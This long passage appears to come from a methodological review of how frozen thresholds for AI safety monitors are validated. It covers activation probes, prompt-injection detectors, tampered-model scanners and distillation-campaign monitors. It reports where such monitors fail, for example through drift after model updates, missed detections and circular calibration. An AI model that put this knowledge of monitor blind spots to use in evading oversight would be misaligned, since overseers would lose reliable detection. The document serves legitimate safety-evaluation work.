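Mahato and Ren tested their probe at three layers of the robot's model and got AUROCs of 0.952 at layer 8, 0.801 at layer 10 and 0.972 at layer 16. They had no documented rule for picking these layers, so they report all three and don't treat layer 16 as an independent choice. Reporting every candidate avoids having to select one. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory, takes the same approach. It cites Kriegeskorte and colleagues on double dipping and analyses the whole brain to avoid selecting regions that had already shown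 an effect. An operator still has to choose a layer for the deployed monitor, and needs fresh data to test that choice.

Excluding awkward cases after seeing the results has a similar effect. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) monitored a language model that repeatedly revises its own answers and counted 170 regressions, or drops in quality, over 3,780 cycles (4.5%). One task accounted for 117 of them. The group reports a rate of 0.7% without that task and says this validates their method of estimating regression risk, but from the counts the rate would be about 1.4%. The task may well be unusual, but an operator can't know in advance which tasks will be outliers.

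### Related items on both sides of a split

A held-out item is a weak test if the pilot set contains a close copy of it. Suppose each method in the invented grid stands for one long training run, and period 2 consists of later checkpoints from the same run. A2 would then have the same training data and random seed as A1, and much of the same learned structure. Testing on A2 could show whether the threshold still works after further training of that run, but not whether it would work on a new run with method A.

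Mahato and Ren's study has this problem because they tested their probe on episodes that were recorded separately but had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the episodes used to fit it. The probe was fitted to episodes in which a black rectangle covered part of the robot's view, and its AUROC in the test was 0.972. When they applied the same probe to episodes with a shifted image, the AUROC fell to 0.689. Those episodes also reused the starting positions, so the drop reflects the new distortion and doesn't show how much the reuse inflated either number. Mahato and Ren accordingly claim only that the probe separates the recorded steps, not that it predicts failure in independent episodes.

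A benchmark can also contain unnoticed copies. Liu built one test set by planting three kinds of attack, one at a time, in the data that an agent's tools return. If an attack left an output unchanged, Liu labelled that output benign. The 585 benign outputs are therefore all copies of at most 339 clean ones, and the counts suggest that 195 outputs each appear three times. A random split would put copies of the same output in both halves. Liu's second test set uses five other kinds of attack, but its benign outputs come from the same 339. A developer who set a threshold on the first set and tested it on the second would measure detection on new attacks, but would measure false positives largely on outputs already used to set the threshold.

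The monitor's training data can also overlap with the test data. Liu found that one detector, PIGuard, had been trained on 1,116 complete inputs from the BIPIA benchmark. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 95.1% of BIPIA's attacks and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. Overlap in the attack text alone seems to matter less. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the 62 attacks inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those from its training data and 55.8% of the others. The comparison is rough because only nine attacks were new to PIGuard, but it suggests that searching for matching strings is a poor way to test whether two datasets are independent.

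### Danger labels that depend on the score

Validation can be circular even on new items if the labels depend on the monitor's own flags. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 transcripts are dangerous, and the monitor flags 30 transcripts, including 12 of the dangerous ones. If reviewers read only those 30 and the developer records the rest as safe, the eight missed transcripts are counted as safe. The measured detection rate is then 100%, although the true rate is 60%. Reviewers could look for misses in a random sample of the 970 unflagged transcripts, but a sample of 100 would have about a 42% chance of containing none of the eight.

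SAHOO has a related weakness. Its Goal Drift Index combines four measures of how far a model's answers have moved from its original ones in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution. In the calibration phase, people labelled whether answers had drifted substantially. Sahoo and colleagues used those labels to learn the weights of the four measures and chose the threshold with the best F1. In the main experiment, on 189 tasks, they reported that the average index stayed below the threshold of 0.44, ranging from 0.32 to 0.35 depending on the type of task.

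The researchers describe no new human labels of drift for the main runs, so the evidence that drift stayed low is the index itself, whose accuracy on those runs is unknown. A run also stops when its index exceeds the threshold, so the monitor limits the values later used to judge it. The researchers suggest that the weights generalise across types of task, but they applied one learned set to all three, which doesn't test whether other weights would have worked better.

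The main runs included one separate measure, which checked whether answers obeyed explicit rules. It found 170 violations in the truthfulness tasks and none in coding or mathematics. The average drift index was also highest for truthfulness, at 0.354, but well below 0.44. Sahoo and colleagues could have tested whether the index was higher in the cycles with violations, though breaking a rule isn't the same as drift.

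The paper also doesn't specify whether the 189 tasks in the main experiment include the calibration tasks, and it gives the number of calibration tasks as six in one place and 18 in another. At most 18 of the 189 tasks could overlap, so the missing labels are the more serious problem.

### Repeated tests on one held-out set

Suppose the developer of the invented grid freezes a threshold, tests it on C2 and finds 20 false alarms. The developer changes the score, derives a new threshold from A1 and B1, freezes it and tests again on C2. After several rounds, a version passes. Although none of the thresholds were derived from C2, the developer used the C2 results to decide when to stop.

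A random metric with a frozen cut-off has only a 4% chance of classifying at least seven of eight conditions correctly, but the chance that at least one of ten independent tries does so is 30%, and with twenty tries it is 51% (right-hand column of the noise table). Kramár and colleagues selected a Gemini probe by its test results, which is a mild example of this problem. A later section covers the further consequences of using held-out data to reset the threshold itself.

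### What does leave-one-out test?

When developers have few conditions, they often use leave-one-out cross-validation. They set aside one condition, derive the threshold from the others, use it to classify the one they set aside, and repeat this for every condition.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner for language models whose safety training someone may have removed. The scanner measures how far apart a model's activations lie for harmful and harmless prompts, in standard deviations. Models above 3.5 pass, those between 2.0 and 3.5 get a warning, and those below 2.0 are rated critical. Messenger derived these thresholds as midpoints on a set of 14 models. Accuracy on the same models was 100% for any pass threshold from 3.5 to 4.5, but 71% (10 of 14) under leave-one-out validation.

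The 100% accuracy is hard to reconcile with the scores Messenger lists. Two models modified to comply with harmful requests scored 4.54 and 5.45, so both pass, and one ordinary instruction-tuned model scored 1.39. Going by each model's category, the original thresholds classify 11 of 14 correctly. By that count, leave-one-out testing misclassified only one more, a Llama model that was one of two in the warning category. The gap between 100% and 71% therefore probably overstates how much the circular test inflated the result.

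Messenger argues that the label was wrong in two of the four leave-one-out errors. Both models had compliance rates above 90% on 20 harmful prompts. Since every model took this test, compliance could replace all the original labels, but the result would then depend on the compliance rate above which a model counts as dangerous. The 3.5 threshold classifies 10 of 14 models correctly if that cutoff is 50%, and 12 if it is 60%. Two ordinary Llama models, with compliance rates of 57%, fall between these cutoffs. Choosing the cutoff after seeing these totals would make the labels depend on the scores again.

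Leave-one-out tests the rule for deriving a threshold, not the threshold the developer deploys. Messenger's recalculated pass threshold ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 depending on which model was left out, so the 71% doesn't describe the published threshold of 3.5. Messenger also notes that leave-one-out doesn't fully separate calibration from evaluation, because it uses the same 14 models for both.

A study of changes in AI judges shows the same limits with even fewer cases. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, examine what happens when developers replace a language model that grades research proposals with a newer version. Their main study covered three such replacements. They propose a short audit of the new judge. Its rules include withholding the judge if it separates sound proposals from flawed ones by less than 0.30 standard deviations, and recalibrating if the old and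 new judges put more than 10% of proposals on different sides of the selection boundary. Zhang and Yang say that they set these thresholds by convention but formalised them late, when they already had data from the fifth of the study's six stages.

Zhang and Yang then chose the disagreement threshold using two replacement judges and tested it on the third, repeating this so that each judge was held out once. The rule passed all three tests, although one was trivial because the new judge gave nearly every proposal the same score. The chosen thresholds were 7%, 7% and 11%, so none of the tests used the audit's proposed threshold of 10%. Zhang and Yang conclude that the result doesn't depend much on the exact threshold, but they don't claim that it will hold for other judges.

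The 0.30 limit has even less support. One new judge had a separation of 0.24 and the other two were above 3, so any limit between 0.24 and 3 would have sorted the three the same way. When Zhang and Yang resampled the proposals, the failing judge fell below 0.30 only 51% of the time.

Zhang and Yang got stronger evidence by keeping the thresholds unchanged when they assessed two later replacements, one by OpenAI and one by DeepSeek. The audit recommended recalibration both times. In the OpenAI case, the judges disagreed on 12.5% of the audit's proposals, just over the limit, and on 33% of a larger pool, which supports the diagnosis. But a rule that always recommended recalibration would also have passed both tests, and neither case shows whether the audit would correctly withhold a new judge that had failed.

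### Remedies and their limits

Nested cross-validation extends leave-one-out to every choice the developer makes. For each condition left out, the developer uses only the remaining conditions to choose the metric, the layer, the rule and the threshold. This procedure would do no better than chance on average if applied to the ten random metrics. If the developer picked the best metric using all eight conditions before leaving one out to set the threshold, the result would still be biased.

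Computing a score can also be circular, as when Messenger's scanner picks the layer and direction that best separate 16 pairs of prompts, then measures the separation on those same prompts. This biases the scores upwards, and one model's score of 8.37 lies above its 95% confidence interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger suggests choosing the direction by cross-validation and, until that is done, reporting the lower end of the interval. With that lower figure, four of the six instruction-tuned models that pass would score below 3.5.

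Nested cross-validation has to leave out related conditions together. In the invented grid, the developer would omit both periods of a method at once, leaving only three methods for making every choice. Nested cross-validation also can't undo decisions made before the analysis began. If the developer drew up the list of ten metrics after studying all eight conditions, that knowledge influences every round. The final threshold is derived from all the conditions, so none are left to test it.

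A written lock guards against choices made after seeing the data. Before scoring the held-out conditions, the developer records the version of the monitor, the unit that counts as one alarm, the threshold, the conditions, any exclusions and the result that will count as a failure. In the invented grid, for example, a developer might allow at most nine false alarms in each of the six held-out conditions. Even if the true false-alarm rate were exactly 1% in every condition and all transcripts were independent, at least one condition would exceed nine about 17% of the time. The developer should therefore specify in the lock whether a single excess counts as failure.

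Zhang and Yang wrote six such locks, one for each stage of their study, and logged 17 amendments. Each lock contains digital fingerprints of the settings, prompts and analysis code, which would no longer match if anyone changed the files. The locks protect only what was in them, and Zhang and Yang formalised the audit's thresholds only after they had data from the fifth stage. Fingerprints also don't prove when they were made, so a lock is more convincing if the developer deposits it somewhere with a public date.

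The simplest protection against repeated tests is to use each held-out set only once. This is difficult when each set is a whole condition, because a developer may wait months for a new training method and then use it up testing a monitor that fails.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets an analyst check more results against one held-out set. The analyst accesses the held-out data only through the algorithm. If a result on the training data roughly agrees with the held-out result, the algorithm returns the training result. If they disagree, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops returning results. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of "bad" hypotheses this approach can handle grows only with the square of the size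 of the held-out set.

The approach isn't much help when there are only a few conditions. Thresholdout's protection depends on the quantity

ε = 2B / (σn),

where B is the budget, σ is the amount of noise and n is the number of independent held-out units. Any one unit can change the probability of a given set of answers by a factor of at most e^ε. With 3,000 independent transcripts, a budget of one and noise of five percentage points, that factor is 1.01, so the answers reveal almost nothing about any single transcript. With six conditions as the units, the factor is nearly 800, which is no real protection. The algorithm can therefore stop a developer from fitting a monitor to particular transcripts, but not from fitting it to the six conditions they came from.

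Publishing failed predictions lets readers judge how many attempts came before a success. In the noise table, seven correct conditions out of eight would be surprising from one frozen metric but not from the best of ten, and a reader who sees only the success can't tell how many metrics were tried. Zhang and Yang list every test they ran, including the failures. They had predicted that a simple formula for converting old scores into new ones would explain at least two-thirds of the average gap between judges. Instead, the formula made the gap larger for both pairs they tried.

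In another analysis, they found that giving both judges a note about a proposal's defects narrowed the gap between them by 0.21 standard deviations more than a mismatched note did. They then repeated the comparison on a third pair of judges, with the sign, scale and test fixed in advance. The new estimate was −0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.33. Because that interval includes the original 0.21, the repeat neither confirmed the effect nor ruled it out.

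## How does holding out later periods differ from holding out new methods?

Holding out later periods tests whether a threshold keeps working as time passes. Holding out new methods tests whether it works on training methods, attack types or other techniques that the pilot set did not contain. A threshold can pass one test and fail the other, so a good result is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the developer chose the held-out data.

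### What does each kind of split test?

In a random split, the developer shuffles the pilot transcripts, derives the threshold from some of them and tests it on the rest. Shuffling makes the two parts exchangeable, so any difference between their false-positive rates comes from sampling error. The test therefore avoids the optimistic bias of evaluating a threshold on the data used to set it. It can't detect a shift in scores between conditions, because both parts contain the same conditions.

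A temporal hold-out tests the threshold on data from after the pilot period. Usage, attacks and the monitored model may all have changed by then. The developer doesn't choose these changes and may not know about all of them. Passing the test shows only that the threshold still works under the changes that occurred, which may have been slight.

For a method hold-out, the developer chooses what changes, and the strength of the test depends on how much the new method differs from those in the pilot set. If method C in the invented grid were just method A with a different learning rate, a pass on C1 would be little evidence that the threshold works for other new methods.

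| Split | Held-out data in the invented grid | Assumption tested |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Half of the transcripts from A1 and B1 | The threshold works on new transcripts from the pilot conditions |
| Temporal | A2 and B2 | Scores for the pilot methods are stable over time |
| Method | C1 and D1 | Scores for new methods resemble those for the pilot methods |
| Both at once | C2 and D2 | The threshold works when method and period both change |

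A threshold can work on familiar material and fail on new material. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a classifier that flags an AI agent's email reply if it closely resembles emails the agent has retrieved, because such a reply may be passing on instructions planted by an attacker. Xiao set the threshold on legitimate replies. In an early experiment, the test replies used the same request templates as the calibration replies, and the threshold raised no false alarms. In the main experiment, Xiao used new templates and new formats for the source emails. The threshold flagged none of the 192 calibration replies for either of two language models, but it flagged 15 of 192 test replies from one model (8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (36%).

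### The source of the distinction in medicine

These types of test come from research on clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. Altman and Royston (*Statistics in Medicine*, 2000) noted that validating such a model is generally taken to mean showing that it works for patients other than those it was derived from. Later work distinguished how those patients can differ. The TRIPOD reporting guideline (Collins, Reitsma and colleagues, *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, 2015) lists patients from a later period, from another hospital or country, from a different care setting, and of another type, such as children when the model was developed on adults.

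External validation is usually divided into temporal, geographical and domain validation. De Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, distinguish it from internal validation, which uses new data from the same population. A random split is internal validation. Holding out later periods corresponds to temporal validation, and holding out new methods is closest to domain validation because it changes the kind of case being scored. Geographical validation would be like moving a monitor to another company's traffic.

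According to the review *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a test of generalisability is stronger when the new patients differ more from the original ones. Temporal validation at the same hospital is therefore a relatively mild test. *Temporal External Validation of a Customized Fetal Body Mass Index Percentile Model* describes a model developed on 7,864 cases from 2002 to 2021 and tested on 4,441 cases from 2022 to 2025 at the same centre. The paper notes that this doesn't test whether the model would work at other institutions.

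Many studies run only one kind of test. The counts in *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a review of cancer research, imply that 17 of 56 studies tested their models only on later periods and nine only in other places. Another 29 changed both period and place, but a study like that can't separate the two effects unless some of its test patients differ from the training patients in only one of them.

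The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updates an earlier reporting guideline to cover machine learning. Researchers who follow it report how they identified any thresholds and how their development and evaluation data differ, but it doesn't prescribe which tests to run.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

The developer's written lock must state what result counts as a pass. In the invented grid, a condition passes if its false-positive rate is at most 2%, or 10 false alarms among 500 safe transcripts. This limit is twice the 1% target, which leaves room for chance and a small shift in scores.

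The next table gives the chance of passing for different true rates, assuming that the transcripts are independent.

| True false-positive rate (invented grid) | Chance that the condition passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 2% | 58% |
| 3% | 11% |
| 4% | 1% |

The limit reliably flags a condition with a true rate of 4%, but one with a true rate of 3% still passes about one time in nine. If all six held-out conditions have a true rate of 1%, there is an 8% chance that at least one fails.

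Passing doesn't show with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is below 2%. Showing that would require at most four false alarms in a condition, and a monitor with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce so few only 44% of the time. A developer who wants to show this needs more transcripts from each condition.

### Separating the effects of time and method

New methods usually arrive later than old ones. A developer who derives a threshold from methods A and B in period 1 may find that the next available data come from methods C and D in period 2. If the threshold fails on those data, the developer can't tell whether the change of method or the change of period was responsible, because the two are confounded.

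The table shows three sets of invented results. C2 and D2 have the same numbers of false alarms in each set, and both conditions fail because those numbers exceed the limit of 10.

| Cause of the failure (invented) | A2 | B2 | C1 | D1 | C2 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 19 | 18 | 5 | 6 | 20 | 17 |
| New methods | 6 | 4 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 17 |
| Small effects of both | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 20 | 17 |

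In the top row, the threshold passes on new methods but fails on later periods. In the middle row, the reverse is true. In the bottom row, the threshold passes both tests and fails only when the period and the method change together.

The result in the bottom row can occur even if the effects of time and method only add together. Suppose safe scores in the pilot set follow a normal curve and the threshold sits 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, which gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If either the later period or the new method alone raises all scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, the rate becomes 1.9%, just within the limit. If both do, scores rise by half a standard deviation and the rate becomes 3.4%, which exceeds the limit.

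Shifts can also cancel out. If the later period raises safe scores and the new methods lower them by the same amount, the threshold will pass on C2 and D2 even though it fails on A2 and B2.

The remedy is a crossed design, in which the developer tests every combination of method and period. The developer can then also measure whether the changes interact, by comparing mean safe scores:

interaction = (C2 − C1) − (A2 − A1).

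Suppose the mean scores are 20 in A1, 24 in A2 and 24 in C1. If the mean in C2 is 28, the two shifts add up and the interaction is zero. If it is 35, the combination has raised scores by 7 points more than the sum of the separate shifts. Mean scores suit this comparison better than false-positive rates because the developer chose the threshold to make the rate low in the pilot conditions.

A crossed design can be hard to complete. A2 and B2 are usually easy to collect, since the developer only has to keep using the old methods for a while, but C1 may never have existed if researchers invented method C in period 2. The developer could create it by applying method C to an old model, or by running stored prompts from period 1 through a model trained with C, but could not recreate how attackers of the time would have responded. Even without C1, if the threshold passes on A2 and B2 and fails on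 C2 and D2, the passage of time alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

In Xiao's experiment, the request templates and the source formats both changed between calibration and testing. The two changes are confounded, so Xiao doesn't attribute the false alarms to either one.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, had the same difficulty when they kept activation probes and their thresholds fixed while replacing the language model. The false-positive rate changed by at least a factor of two in eight of nine cases in one phase of the study and in three of nine in the other. In the first phase, most updates turned a base model into one trained to follow instructions, and the probes read raw prompts. The second phase mostly covered updates to models that already followed instructions, and it used chat formatting and different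 data. Because the prompt format and data also changed, Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the kind of update.

Running the same unmodified model on two types of graphics processor ruled out one other explanation, a change of hardware. The ratio of the two false-positive rates stayed between 0.9995 and 1.0029 at all 17 layers checked.

The remedy depends on the cause. If scores drift over time for every method, the developer needs to check the threshold regularly. If the threshold fails only on new methods, a separate threshold for each method may be enough. De Hond and colleagues similarly suggest that in medicine, poor results in a new domain may call for a separate algorithm.

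### Leave-one-method-out

A developer with data on several methods can apply leave-one-out testing to whole methods. In the invented grid, the developer derives a threshold in each round from the period 1 transcripts of three methods and tests it on the fourth. Clinical researchers do the same with hospitals and call it internal-external validation. *Prediction models need appropriate internal, internal-external, and external validation* (Steyerberg and Harrell, 2015) lists it between internal and external validation.

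Each round produces its own threshold. Suppose that, for each remaining method, the developer finds the score that 1% of its safe transcripts exceed, then uses the highest of these scores as the threshold. The left-out method passes if at most 2% of its safe transcripts exceed that threshold.

| Method left out (invented) | Score exceeded by 1% of its safe transcripts | Score exceeded by 2% | Threshold from the other three | Result |
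|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 55 | 74 | Pass |
| B | 61 | 57 | 74 | Pass |
| C | 66 | 63 | 74 | Pass |
| D | 74 | 70 | 66 | Fail |

The rule passes on three of the four methods, but C passes only because D is in the pilot set. A developer who had only A and B would have frozen the threshold at 61, which fails on both C and D, and the rotation never tests that threshold. The rotation does show that the rule can fail when a new method produces higher scores than any seen before, which is the situation a developer most needs to prepare for. A threshold of 74 is also likely to miss more dangerous transcripts than one of 61, and the table doesn't include those misses.

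Rotating the periods in the same way would be a mistake, because some thresholds would then rely on data from after the period they are tested on. De Hond and colleagues describe a "waterfall" design that extends the development period step by step. The developer can test each new threshold on the data that come next, as an operator would have to.

The same problem can arise in leave-one-method-out testing. If the developer leaves out method C but derives the threshold from both periods of A, B and D, a test on C's period 1 transcripts uses later data to judge earlier transcripts. Deriving and testing the threshold on period 1 data alone limits the test to a change of method.

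### Testing detection as well as false alarms

All the transcripts in the invented grid are safe, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would meet the 2% limit in every condition. The held-out set therefore also needs dangerous conditions, with a minimum detection rate fixed in advance.

In one of Shire and Kim's cases, an update cut the false-positive rate to about a twentieth of its former level, which would meet the 2% limit, while the detection rate fell from 74% to 37%. In Xiao's study, one of the two language models never passed on the planted instructions in 72 attempts, so the classifier had nothing to detect, although its false alarms on that model's legitimate replies were easy to count.

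Each training method should produce both safe and dangerous models. If methods A and B produced only safe models and C and D only dangerous ones, a monitor that only recognised the training method would appear to detect danger perfectly.

Dangerous models are scarce, but researchers can make them on purpose. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions. Each question had a correct answer and a subtly harmful one, and Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers, called the dose, from 0% to 100%. The questions and the amount of training were the same at every dose, so only the harmful content differed.

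Kaplan compared each model with the 0% version, which was fine-tuned only on harmless data, instead of the original model, because fine-tuning on harmless data has effects of its own. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct advice alone. In Qwen3.5-9B, training on correct advice shifted an internal measure of power-seeking about twice as much as the further shift from harmful content, though the model's behaviour didn't become less aligned. An activation monitor whose threshold was set only on unmodified models could therefore raise false alarms on harmless fine-tuned ones. The 0% version is a good safe condition for testing this.

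Kaplan measured the behavioural change by asking 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would seek more resources or autonomy than its task required. A separate language model judged whether each answer was aligned. Kaplan first checked the measurement by sampling every model twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two samples excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

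Kaplan also calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. This was about 3 percentage points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, and about 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama.

The table gives the results for Qwen. Changes are in percentage points relative to the 0% version, and a negative number means fewer aligned answers.

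| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off | Harmful medical answers with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 54% |

With a series like this, a developer could report the dose at which a frozen threshold starts to raise alarms, which is more informative than a detection rate for one badly corrupted model. But the developer would first need to define what counts as dangerous. At a dose of 75%, the model behaves almost normally with reasoning on and much worse with it off. A monitor that reads transcripts might correctly raise no alarm when reasoning is on, but one meant to assess the model itself should raise an alarm in both settings.

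The developer also needs to label individual transcripts, because many medical answers are harmless even at a dose of 100%. The judge rated only 54% of them harmful at that dose. It recognised 77% of known harmful answers in a separate check, so the true share may be nearer 70%. Counting the harmless answers as dangerous would make the monitor's detection rate look too low.

The danger of a given dose also depends on the model and the type of advice. When Kaplan used risky financial advice at 100%, Llama changed by 41 points, compared with 31 for medical advice. Qwen with reasoning on changed by only 6 points, compared with 12 for medical advice. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately in small models, so the results may not carry over to changes caused by attackers or by a provider's routine updates.

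Held-out dangerous conditions should therefore include kinds of harmful training that the pilot set lacked. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* does this in part. As Kaplan recounts, its researchers built their monitor on four kinds of training data and tested it on three others, including risky financial advice. But they had also used risky financial advice in the sweep that produced their threshold of 0.5, so that dataset was held out for the monitor's score but not for the threshold.

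## What has happened to frozen thresholds as time passed?

The false-positive rates of frozen thresholds have moved far from their targets, sometimes within months and sometimes after a single model update. Two studies from late 2026 measured this, one with an unchanged monitor as users' behaviour changed, and the other by replacing the language model that the monitor reads and reusing the same prompts.

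### A year of chat traffic

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) built a monitor for distillation campaigns, in which someone collects a model's answers to many prompts and uses them to train another model. An attacker can spread the prompts over many accounts so that each account looks ordinary. The monitor therefore looks for groups of accounts whose combined prompts are unusual.

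A text encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The monitor combines these into a profile for each account and compares the profiles with typical traffic from the previous four weeks. It then scores the group of accounts that depart from typical traffic in the most similar way. Each window of traffic gets one score, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean windows (those in which Khilar planted no campaign) that raise an alarm.

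The traffic came from WildChat, with each anonymised internet address standing in for an account. Khilar made all the design choices on 56 weeks of data, from April 2023 to April 2024, containing about a million user messages. On these data, thresholds set once on early weeks for a 1% false-alarm rate produced the 12% rate mentioned in the first section. According to Khilar, the rate exceeded the target because the later weeks contained users more extreme than any in the calibration weeks, and because the traffic as a whole had drifted away from the fixed sample used to represent normal traffic.

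Khilar also compared three ways of setting the threshold on eight held-out weeks, this time with a target of 5%.

| How the threshold was set (5% target) | False alarms, windows of 100 accounts | False alarms, windows of 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on early weeks | 18.8% | 56.2% |
| Again each week, from recent weeks | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Again each week, with every week compared to the traffic just before it | 3.4% | 28.7% |

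Using recent weeks as the pilot set brought false alarms in the smaller windows back to the target. In the larger windows, it halved false alarms but left them at about five times the target, so a recent pilot set was not enough to make the threshold reliable.

### Resampling accounts and resampling weeks

A developer who wants a 1% threshold needs many clean weeks as examples, but a year has only 52. The usual shortcut is to create artificial weeks by drawing accounts at random from past traffic. Khilar found that thresholds set this way also fired far too often.

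The shortcut fails because ordinary users often act alike. Many students work on the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send near-identical prompts from several accounts. Suppose that each of 30 past weeks had 300 accounts, and that in one of those weeks ten accounts belonged to students with the same assignment. If the developer draws 300 of the 9,000 accounts to make an artificial week, the chance that it includes two or more of the ten students is about 4%. The artificial weeks therefore lack the groups that produce the highest scores in real weeks, so the threshold is too low.

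Khilar tested this explanation on simulated users whose coordination could be varied. At the strongest setting, thresholds based on resampled accounts fired on 31% of clean windows for one detector and on all of them for another. Thresholds based on whole past windows fired on 0.6%. Whole windows work better because they preserve the clusters and trends that will appear in future traffic. But they give the developer far fewer independent examples, because each week then counts as one example.

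The choice of score also mattered. When Khilar used the preceding eight weeks to set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate and applied them to whole weekly populations, only the two-scale test stayed near the target, at 0.7%. The other detectors ranged from 2.9% to 14.2%. The two-scale test measures how tightly a group's prompts cluster by broad topic and subtracts how tightly they cluster as near-duplicates. Changes in traffic or in the number of accounts affect both measurements, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of the effect.

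Another detector had a higher AUROC for a campaign of generated mathematics problems, 0.97 against 0.88, but it raised false alarms in 4.1% of clean windows. A developer choosing by AUROC would have picked the detector with the less stable threshold.

### One frozen run on 17 later weeks

Khilar had already used the last 24 of the 56 weeks repeatedly to compare designs, so results on those weeks were likely to be too favourable, as in the circular validation described earlier. Khilar then froze the whole pipeline, wrote down 13 predictions and ran the pipeline once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, using the 31 weeks before them only as history for calibration.

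It isn't entirely clear whether the thresholds themselves were frozen. Khilar writes that every threshold came from the 31 history weeks, but also says the thresholds used all prior weeks, which for a late test week would include earlier test weeks. If the second description is right, the run tested a frozen rule for setting thresholds, and the thresholds could change from week to week.

The table gives the results for a 1% target. The first false-alarm column uses windows of 64 to 252 accounts, and the second repeats the test with another text encoder. "Hollowed selection" chooses accounts by the direction in which they depart from typical traffic, regardless of how unusual each one is on its own. "Multi-outlier selection" does the same for up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score. The volume scan checks for surges in particular topics, with thresholds from the preceding eight weeks.

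| Detector | False alarms, main encoder | False alarms, second encoder | False alarms, whole weekly populations | Mathematics campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-scale test | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 86–90% |
| Hollowed selection | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Multi-outlier selection | 1.9% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 97–100% |
| Volume scan | 1.5% | 6.2% | 11.3% | 48–84% |

The three main detectors did much better than the thresholds set once on early weeks, and they caught about as many of these campaigns as they had during development. Khilar advises providers to expect about twice the nominal false-alarm rate. That advice is based on little data, because with the main encoder only two or three of the 17 weeks had any false alarms. The second encoder is also closely related to the first, so its results don't provide independent confirmation.

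Hollowed selection raised no false alarms in 960 clean windows during development, but its false-alarm rate was 1.9% in the frozen run. Tuning the design on the development weeks may explain some of the difference, but the traffic had also changed. To measure how much ordinary users act alike, Khilar compared the strongest pattern shared by accounts in real weeks with the strongest pattern left after shuffling prompts between accounts. A ratio of 1 would mean that accounts are no more alike than expected by chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones.

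Khilar could not have predicted this rise from the development data. The later weeks came from a different release of WildChat, so differences in data collection may explain part of the rise.

The false-alarm rates also depend on what ordinary customers do. When Khilar added ten harmless accounts that were running a mathematics benchmark, the three main detectors fired 87% to 100% of the time with the main encoder. A rate of about 2% therefore holds only while such customers are rare. An API provider would probably have more of them than appear in WildChat, a dataset of consumer chats.

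### Sixteen model updates

Shire and Kim, whose frozen probes appeared in the previous section, tested 16 updates between publicly available models of up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on two sets of prompts, for a total of 18 cases.

For each case, they trained a linear probe on the old model's activations, using 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts. They set the threshold so that at most 1% of another 1,000 or 5,000 benign prompts reached it. They then ran the same test prompts through the old and new models, with the probe and threshold unchanged. To reduce the influence of chance, they repeated the calculation for 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into calibration and test sets.

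The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the base version of Mistral-7B was replaced by the version trained to follow instructions. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that case, and no other case had a larger change. The table shows seven of the 18 cases.

| Update | Phase of study | New false-positive rate as a multiple of the old | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
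| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 1 | 17.4 | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 2 | 5.9 | 71% to 90% | 0.973 to 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1 | 3.2 | 42% to 57% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 2 | 2.3 | 77% to 84% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1 | 1.6 | 37% to 43% | 0.909 to 0.913 |
| OLMo-2 7B, first to second fine-tuned version | 2 | 1.05 | 83% to 84% | 0.986 to 0.986 |
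| Mistral-7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.055 | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The multiple for the first row is an average of 1,000 ratios, so it differs slightly from 15.12 divided by 1.01.

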